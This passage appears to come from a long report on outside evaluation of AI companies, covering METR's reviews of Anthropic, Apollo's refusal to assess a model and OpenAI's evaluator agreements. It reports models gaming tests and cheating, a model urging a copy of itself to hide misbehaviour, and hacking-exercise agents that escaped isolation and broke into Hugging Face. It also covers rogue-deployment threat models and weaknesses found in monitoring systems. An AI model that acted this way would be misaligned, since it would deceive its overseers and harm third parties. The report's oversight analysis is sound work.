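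None of the games included a company that resisted the auditors. The organisers wanted the auditors to have what the rules promised, and they had no product to launch or lawsuit to fear, as real developers may. *Outsider Oversight* describes social scientists who tried to work with Facebook and received late replies, incomplete data and no clear guide to what the data meant. Apple likewise gave Bromwich documents and interviews but withheld the conclusions he most wanted. Future games could test the effect of such resistance by having the organisers delay some material and withhold the rest, without telling the auditors what is missing.

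## The record of AI evaluations done from outside the company

Most of what the public knows about how AI developers treat outside evaluators comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI agents could escape their developers' control. METR has mostly worked from outside the companies, testing models over the internet or reviewing documents. Since 2023, developers have shared far more with it and given it more freedom to publish, but they can still withhold evidence, and METR still depends on their invitation.

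### The 2023 pilots

METR began as a team called ARC Evals inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some people took it for an auditor, but METR said nobody should think it had audited either model, and called the work informal pilots or research collaborations. Because of confidentiality agreements, it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect a release.

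METR's access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. METR could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never tested the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. METR's denial that it was an auditor is credible, because an organisation hoping for more evaluation work would benefit from being called one.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

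*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, argues that the company's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models took on their own. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues describe the report as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. METR reviewed the report, and its list of publications, *Updates*, shows four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by November 2026. Anthropic's current policy promises only to "work towards" regular outside review, a phrase that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

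The table compares the terms of four of the five reviews.

| Review published | Time METR had | What Anthropic showed METR | Anthropic's control over METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About ten weeks | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, one staff interview | Checked it for confidential material and changed nothing |
| March 2026 | About four weeks | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could veto publication; METR reworded one point |
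| May 2026 | About nine weeks | Supplement to the report, internal review, questions from a staff survey | Could veto publication; removed nothing |
| November 2026, with a companion assessment | About eleven weeks | Private version of the report, extensive internal data, about 15 staff interviews | Could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions and asked the company to confirm each one. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about bad intentions in its reasoning. This mattered because a model that is penalised for admitting to cheating may learn to cheat without admitting it. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked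 again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what Anthropic's employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview is weak reassurance. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into its newer models, and it acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable against a developer trying to game the review.

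METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might act on bad goals almost by instinct, without writing out any reasoning for testers to read. It still agreed that the risk was low and thought Anthropic's few redactions, mostly about training methods, were justified. A draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, but the published version listed three and nine. Anthropic had rewritten some passages and explained others, as a company should during a review. But readers could not see the draft, so they could not tell whether METR had dropped an issue too easily.

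In March 2026 METR avoided this problem by publishing two reviews of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. One covered the report as METR first received it. The other, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered the version that Anthropic had revised after reading METR's comments. The revision removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original.

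METR's criticism was now sharper. It thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of Anthropic's tests as artificial, and it was uncertain whether the tests would have caught a model hiding its goals. Opus 4.6 had also cheated in more than 10 per cent of one set of runs on METR's own tasks. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic had released the model six days before METR's review began, so the review could not have affected the release.

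In May METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's case, on the danger that AI could take over AI research and speed it up. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR had noted in March that five of the 16 first answered differently, and that Anthropic then contacted them about their answers.

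METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five had never directly answered the question, but Anthropic had counted the person as a no. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who thought the chance was 40 per cent would give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a danger level, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

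METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion from the evidence in the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests, and because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that the model was automating research. Like Huawei's engineers in Banbury, METR found more fault as it learned more, although the survey was also more central to the report it reviewed in May.

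METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its filters in that area, according to a security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR might not have found the gap either, but a review of one section can make a whole report look more thoroughly checked than it is.

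### A public report on four companies

In February and March 2026 METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

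The companies could not veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made only minor edits to improve accuracy or add information. These terms were clearly better than those of the Anthropic reviews in March and May. However, METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without the public knowing. METR offered this option to get companies to join. Four companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth left after a bad private report. If one did, the public report would make the industry look safer than it was. METR could have named every company at the start, though some might then have refused to take part.

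The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. Some vivid details that supported its main claims were removed without any note.

METR also admitted that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A careful evaluator might drop weak, marginal claims anyway. But the evaluator decides which claims are weak, and Moore and colleagues would expect a wish for good relations to influence that decision without the evaluator noticing.

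METR has been more open about this problem than any other overseer I know of in these cases. The monitors Ford and Hess interviewed said that their reputations kept them honest. METR stood by its conclusions, and nobody outside the process can say what a less friendly evaluator would have written. One reader commented under METR's online summary of the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

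METR depends on AI companies for access, not fees. It accepts no money from them, and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it does use a significant amount of free computing on their models. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR could survive without any single company, but it could not continue its assessments without access to the companies' models and data. In the fee calculation described earlier, future access therefore takes the place of future fees.

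### OpenAI's approval of a June 2026 note

OpenAI kept more control over what METR published. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with outside testers. The testers must get written approval before they publish, and both the contract terms and the testers' work are confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results, but a tester who wants another contract could still feel pressure to report favorably.

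OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's June 2026 note on the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tested the finished model and a version without safeguards, and could read the raw reasoning. It usually reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success, and METR trusted neither figure. METR relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

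The note still contains findings unfavourable to OpenAI. METR reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR considered OpenAI's openness about them a good sign.

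OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, much as it had after the 2023 pilots. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions after the check. METR could freely publish results that depended only on public information, so OpenAI had the most power over material that only an evaluator with special access could provide.

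METR's own rules also limit what its staff say. METR tells them not to comment on AI companies using non-public information, and to avoid sweeping statements, such as that a company has nothing close to some ability, except in official communications. These rules protect secrets and keep companies willing to share them, but they also make it hard for an employee worried by what they have seen to say so in public.

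### More access and more redactions

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR's review of the section on misaligned models came out on 20 October. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went further. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In the public version of its report, Anthropic had estimated that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than double. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the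 private version that METR read, where its central estimate was just below double but it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators. Without access to the private version, METR could not have shown the public how close the estimate was to the threshold.

METR also published a broader assessment, concluding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Mowshowitz reproduces METR's account of the evidence in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, data on computing and spending, and internal surveys. It also allowed about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics, and two of its researchers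 met METR frequently.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. METR could state its main conclusions freely in the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss. Apple had refused to tell its monitor the conclusions of a review, whereas Anthropic told METR a great deal but withheld much of it from the public.

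Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, and an independent party might have removed much of the same material, but Anthropic benefited from the secrecy and also decided how much was necessary. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers cannot judge whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from it.

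Over the five reviews, METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence grew stronger and its access to company data grew wider, the opposite of what the theories of gradual capture predict. But Anthropic's models also became much more capable over that year, so an evaluator whose standards had slipped a little could still have sounded more worried. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk ratings throughout. The ratings may have been right, since no catastrophe followed, but risks this small can be badly underestimated for years without anyone noticing.

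The conclusion that Anthropic was speeding up was also not purely bad news for the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and some investors may have welcomed evidence of rapid progress. A finding that delayed a release would have been a harder test of the relationship.

### Apollo Research declines to assess a model

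An outside evaluator's strongest response to poor conditions is to refuse to give an opinion. The list of evaluations in Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* records that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic published Apollo's reason in its report on the model. Opus 4.6 had remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its real behaviour without substantial further experiments, which would have taken too long.

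If Apollo had published reassuring results with a warning, many readers would have remembered only the results. By refusing, it made clear to them that the tests could not answer the question. METR raised the same concern about Opus 4.6 a month later but still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, partly because of the model's record in public use. Neither was clearly wrong, because METR was judging the overall risk and Apollo was judging what its own tests could show.

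Apollo does not always refuse to assess models that recognise tests. In May 2026 it assessed Meta's Muse Spark, which recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had seen. The time available for testing may explain the difference. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on schedule without Apollo's assessment, so the refusal warned the public but does not seem to have had any consequences for the company.

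### The case for voluntary evaluation, and against it

The main argument for these arrangements is that they already exist. No law required Anthropic to let METR interview its researchers, or four competing companies to show METR their internal models. The work is also quick. METR finished its March review in about four weeks, while Facebook's assessors reported every two years.

Companies that trust an evaluator may also volunteer their mistakes. Anthropic told METR that one of its sabotage tests had flaws, and that a scan of its training tasks had failed on 4 per cent of them. Apple's monitor got little such help. Outside advice can also change how a company tests its models. OpenAI reports that it revised its method for testing the dangers of its open-weight gpt-oss models after outside reviewers commented, and that it published its reasons for rejecting some of their advice.

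METR has also used each agreement to negotiate better terms. In March 2026 Anthropic could veto the review, but by November METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A law passed in 2023 might have locked in much weaker terms, because nobody then knew what access an evaluator needed.

Companies also reasonably fear leaks. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A company can share more with an evaluator it trusts than with one it does not know.

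The main argument against voluntary evaluation is that it works least well on the companies the public most needs checked. A company with something serious to hide can decline to take part, leave quietly or redact the evidence, and the developers that do agree are probably not the worst. In Gujarat, random assignment and backchecks made auditors more honest because plants could not opt out of the new system. METR's reviews are not part of any such system, and no regulator has to act on them. Anthropic has rewritten its reports after METR's criticism, but the published record contains no case of it withdrawing or delaying a model for that reason.

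Nearly all the evidence about these relationships comes from the people in them. METR describes its own access, Anthropic and OpenAI describe their own openness, and journalists and bloggers mostly work from the same documents. METR's admissions against its own interest are therefore the most useful part of the record, though they show only that the problem exists, not how large it is. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full 100-page report and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Someone without a stake in the relationship could then compare what METR wrote with what the public was allowed to read.

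## The record of evaluators working inside AI companies

Some evaluators have moved from testing models over the internet to working in a developer's offices, with its internal systems, records and staff. They can examine things that never leave the company, such as the software that monitors its AI agents. In 2026 METR sent people to work inside Anthropic once and inside OpenAI for two projects. Both companies then promised much wider access, and evaluators and critics have been arguing with OpenAI over whether it has kept its promise.

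### Three weeks at Anthropic

AI developers use their own agents for much of their work, including writing code, and run monitoring systems meant to catch misbehaving agents. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic red-teaming some of these systems, or attacking them to see where they fail. METR published an account on 26 March that reported several new weaknesses.

The exercise covered only part of Anthropic's monitoring and security, so it could not show how well the company monitored its agents overall. But it was a sensible place to start, because the company's engineers can reproduce a flaw in a monitoring system, just as Microsoft's engineers could reproduce errors in its documents. METR later drew on the exercise in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

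That spring, METR had a person working inside Anthropic, was reviewing the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6 under terms that let Anthropic block publication, and was testing Anthropic's internal models for the report on four companies. An overseer with several ties to a company has more to lose from a quarrel, but it also has more chances to notice when the company's answers conflict.

### Six days on the Hugging Face break-in

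In July 2026 OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. On 29 July, about two weeks after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an AI safety nonprofit. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, also an AI safety nonprofit, and was on contract to METR.

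OpenAI first invited the three for two days, then asked them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. The extra visits mattered mostly for the transcripts, which record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. On the first two visits the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third it had 1,196 more, some of them duplicates, which OpenAI had found with a simple search for agents that used the main message board.

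The team then checked whether its data was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. Facebook's privacy assessors tested the controls that managers had listed but did nothing comparable to find out what the list left out.

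The three also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers could not use it either. They could not search the company's systems themselves and had to ask for data. The day before the agreement, METR had published its view that a thorough investigation needs investigators who can run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents (summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The team got interviews and, in the end, nearly all the transcripts.

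OpenAI also limited the questions, which let the investigators examine what the agents had done but hardly anything the company had done. Six of the seven questions were close to ones METR had proposed. OpenAI added the other, which asked whether the nature of the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement ruled out asking whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how good its own inquiry was. It also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

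Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the team had AI agents read them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and used about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. METR took no payment. Wijk and colleagues found that the summaries often uncritically accepted the transcript agents' own views of their conduct, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them. A factory auditor whose only interpreter works for the factory has a similar problem, and neither the auditor nor the team could solve it by being more independent. Using a rival company's model might have been a partial remedy.

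OpenAI could redact anything non-public except a general description of the scope and terms. The team's private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. Citing trade secrets, OpenAI limited the public version to 30 raw quotations, so the team paraphrased some of the rest. The public report came out on 26 August, ten days after the last visit. It opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

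The team also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but it did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication. It admits that worry about discouraging AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. That worry goes beyond an evaluator's ordinary fear of losing one client. A court monitor in Oakland had no reason to soften a report to avoid putting other cities off having a monitor, because those cities would not be asked whether they wanted one.

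### A second project at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with that investigation, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The researchers worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

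METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, citing CNBC, adds that the pilot was not meant to give the public a full view of the system. METR and Redwood expect more openness next time.

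A detailed public list of holes in a live monitoring system could help an attacker, so a short summary was reasonable. But that does not explain why the researchers could not say whether OpenAI had removed anything, since saying that something was removed would not reveal what it was.

OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it relies on in practice, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Most of Microsoft's early fixes to its documents failed when its Technical Committee tested them, so there is some reason to doubt repairs that no outsider has checked. OpenAI was also expanding its monitoring during the pilot, and the evaluators assessed the system only as it stood on 21 July or earlier.

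Even so, one or two outsiders working for three weeks found previously unknown faults at both companies, which is a good result for so little effort. Reading a risk report probably would not have revealed them.

### Pledges, an open letter and an accord

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, and pledged in it to let independent observers evaluate Anthropic's most powerful models from the inside. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

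Neither man had to promise this, and the phrase was less exact than it sounded. Ordinary employees cannot see everything, as OpenAI's researchers found when the company restricted access to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. But employees can usually ask a colleague a question without first agreeing on the scope of an inquiry, and they stay long enough to learn whom to ask.

Six days later Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work and that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said it would pay for Accenture's work directly because the matter was urgent, but that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic was also talking to METR, which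 would cover its own costs.

On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on what would make such evaluators "meaningfully independent". The signatories said that, at a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what the evaluators find. Reuters later reported more than 200 signatures and said the signatories also asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

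The condition on payment is weaker than it looks, because it would have allowed Gujarat's old system. Plants there could hire a different auditor, so no contract needed to tie an auditor's fee to a clean result. Anthropic's remark about pooled money suggests that the company recognizes this problem.

Later in September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that lists independent evaluation among four safety measures. Trump has called it "morally binding". The accord does not specify how to carry out the evaluations, and unlike a city that breaks a consent decree, a company that broke the accord would not face a judge.

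### Who approves the report

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one of them said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

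Both companies disputed part of this. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The pilot that METR and Redwood wrote up two weeks later had not followed that practice, although the pilot's terms dated from the summer.

Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, however, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides built a relationship. A right to comment has some justification, since auditors tend to make more mistakes in their first year with a client. A right to approve goes further, and if evaluators must win the company's trust before they can publish freely, new ones have a strong reason to avoid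 displeasing it in their first reports.

The companies mainly feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. METR, for one, had put people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI within five months, and both companies were expected to go public at very high valuations. The talks covered having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

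Each measure has a drawback. An escort makes it nearly impossible to meet whistleblowers in private, which Perrelli thought a monitor must be able to do. If a ban on working for two companies at once covered whole organisations and not just individual staff, each evaluator would depend on a single developer, without the protection that accounting firms get from having many clients.

A third person, familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators, told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. Where it does, better drafting cannot remove the conflict, so it matters who decides disputed cases, and so far the company has decided them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

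### Three dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job.

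According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while honestly trying to help an outside investigator. Outsiders cannot judge the accounts without the company's evidence.

The dismissals are likely to affect other employees similarly whatever the reason for them. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Much of what overseers learn comes from insiders who want a problem fixed, such as the mine managers whom Braithwaite saw taking inspectors aside. An OpenAI researcher who wants a problem fixed now has a reason to ask a lawyer before talking to an evaluator. The dismissals may therefore have narrowed evaluators' access, even though they changed no agreement.

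Balesni has since said that, in the week he left, he saw outside evaluators haggling with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", given what Altman had already promised in public. He says nobody had a good answer.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for the first phase of its own programme. That same week, California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and what the state called a loss of control. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the programme supported its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz noted that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

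This report has already introduced Apollo Research and METR. Transluce is a research lab that studies how well AI models are tested, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The table gives the terms reported by Mowshowitz, Mother Jones and others. Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's intentions.

| Evaluator | Scope | Duration | Access to staff | Redaction | Reporting |
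|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months, with a team of six | Authorised staff whom OpenAI selects | OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Two public reports, which can explain how redactions affect the conclusions |
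| METR | Misalignment in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a broader test of monitoring is under discussion | No length reported | Staff responsible for the work, as agreed | No specific terms reported | May publish findings |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misalignment after the main training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | No specific terms reported | May publish findings, but not results on models used only inside OpenAI |
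| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by studying models' internals | No length reported | Staff responsible for the work, as agreed | No specific terms reported | Mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some lessons published |

These are four different jobs. In Ford and Hess's terms, Goodfire is an Advisor, since its findings go first to the people whose work it is improving. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. Apollo is closer to an Auditor. It will check four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that hard testing does not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during use inside OpenAI, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

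Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo also negotiated two useful terms. First, if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Refusals can therefore be made public, unlike the silent withdrawals that METR allowed in its report on four companies. Second, UA.News reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it might reflect badly on the company.

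The restrictions are still considerable. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would risk security or would expose intellectual property. Apollo can suggest which staff to talk to about confidential matters, but OpenAI decides. Infobae reports that Apollo must keep a record of formal conversations and work on OpenAI's computers. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluator's team. By contrast, Bromwich had the power to interview any Apple employee, though Apple made the process slow.

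METR and Apollo had both said beforehand what they thought they needed. In October, METR wrote that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". In the two weeks before the announcement, Apollo published principles for embedded evaluation and a paper calling for deep, persistent access (both are listed in Apollo Research's *About Apollo*). Both organizations then accepted less, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

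Transluce said at the start that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluators have no access to Slack, the staff's messaging service, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still calls the evaluators credible and is glad of the work, since no one was forcing OpenAI to do it. I agree with him, and I think his point about commitments is the more serious criticism. A short project can be expanded later, but none of the four has the job that most monitors have, which is to check whether the body they oversee is doing what it promised.

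### Apollo and OpenAI disagree over scope

The disagreement became public within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was treating the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) contrasts this remark with the access OpenAI had announced in November. TechCrunch reported the complaint on 4 December. Outside experts told TechCrunch that such narrow access would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's models act as their developers intend.

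Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. The part of training at issue was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. According to Infobae, Chen said that evaluators had access to the run that used the most computing power in the company's history, along with its transcripts, its monitoring systems and contact with staff. He also said that Apollo could ask for more and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. According to the Arabic-language outlet Elbadil, a member of OpenAI's technical staff known as Roon added that the "one part" was the complete training run of a frontier model.

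The two descriptions are compatible. A record-breaking run produces more material than six people could read in four months, but it is still one part of one model's training. Whether that material is enough depends on which claim Apollo has to check. It could provide much of the evidence on whether that run rewarded subversion. It would provide no direct evidence on whether models had attempted subversion during everyday use inside OpenAI, the third of Apollo's four claims. The agreement has two stages, and OpenAI may intend to provide that evidence in the second.

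Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, concluded in a memo that Apollo had too little access for what it has to verify, and expected Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. But neither Apollo nor OpenAI has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI had cut the scope or Apollo was bargaining in public for the next stage. The other three evaluators declined to comment to TechCrunch or did not reply.

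Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, defended the company's record by saying it had put safety into practice. The latest news reports, including one by the Bosnian outlet N1, mention no settlement. Nobody has given a date for Apollo's reports.

Apple and Bromwich also quarreled over the scope of his work in their first weeks, but a judge could tell them what the order meant. Apollo can only complain in public, as it has done, or refuse to give an opinion, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

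### Doubts about the evaluators

Evaluators also have interests to declare. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This addresses money but not friendship, which is the concern behind the ideas of relational distance and moral seduction.

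METR's reviews of Anthropic, which grew more critical over time, give the critics only limited support. A fair test would need someone else to judge the same material without seeing METR's verdict. OpenAI may have unintentionally set up something close to this. METR's agreement covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Chen's reply suggests that Apollo is working on the same one. METR and Apollo are asking different questions, but the questions overlap enough for a large disagreement to be informative, provided that the two don't share their findings first.

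Accenture presents a more obvious problem because it sells other businesses help with adopting Anthropic's models, under a partnership the two companies announced in December 2025. The open letter would rule out an evaluator with significant other business of this kind. An Accenture team that wrote a damaging report would be criticising a product that its colleagues recommend to clients. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. He is right, which is a reason to choose an evaluator without such a commercial tie.

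Goodfire's possible conflict of interest concerns its ownership. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a company that might still be sold has some reason not to embarrass a likely buyer.

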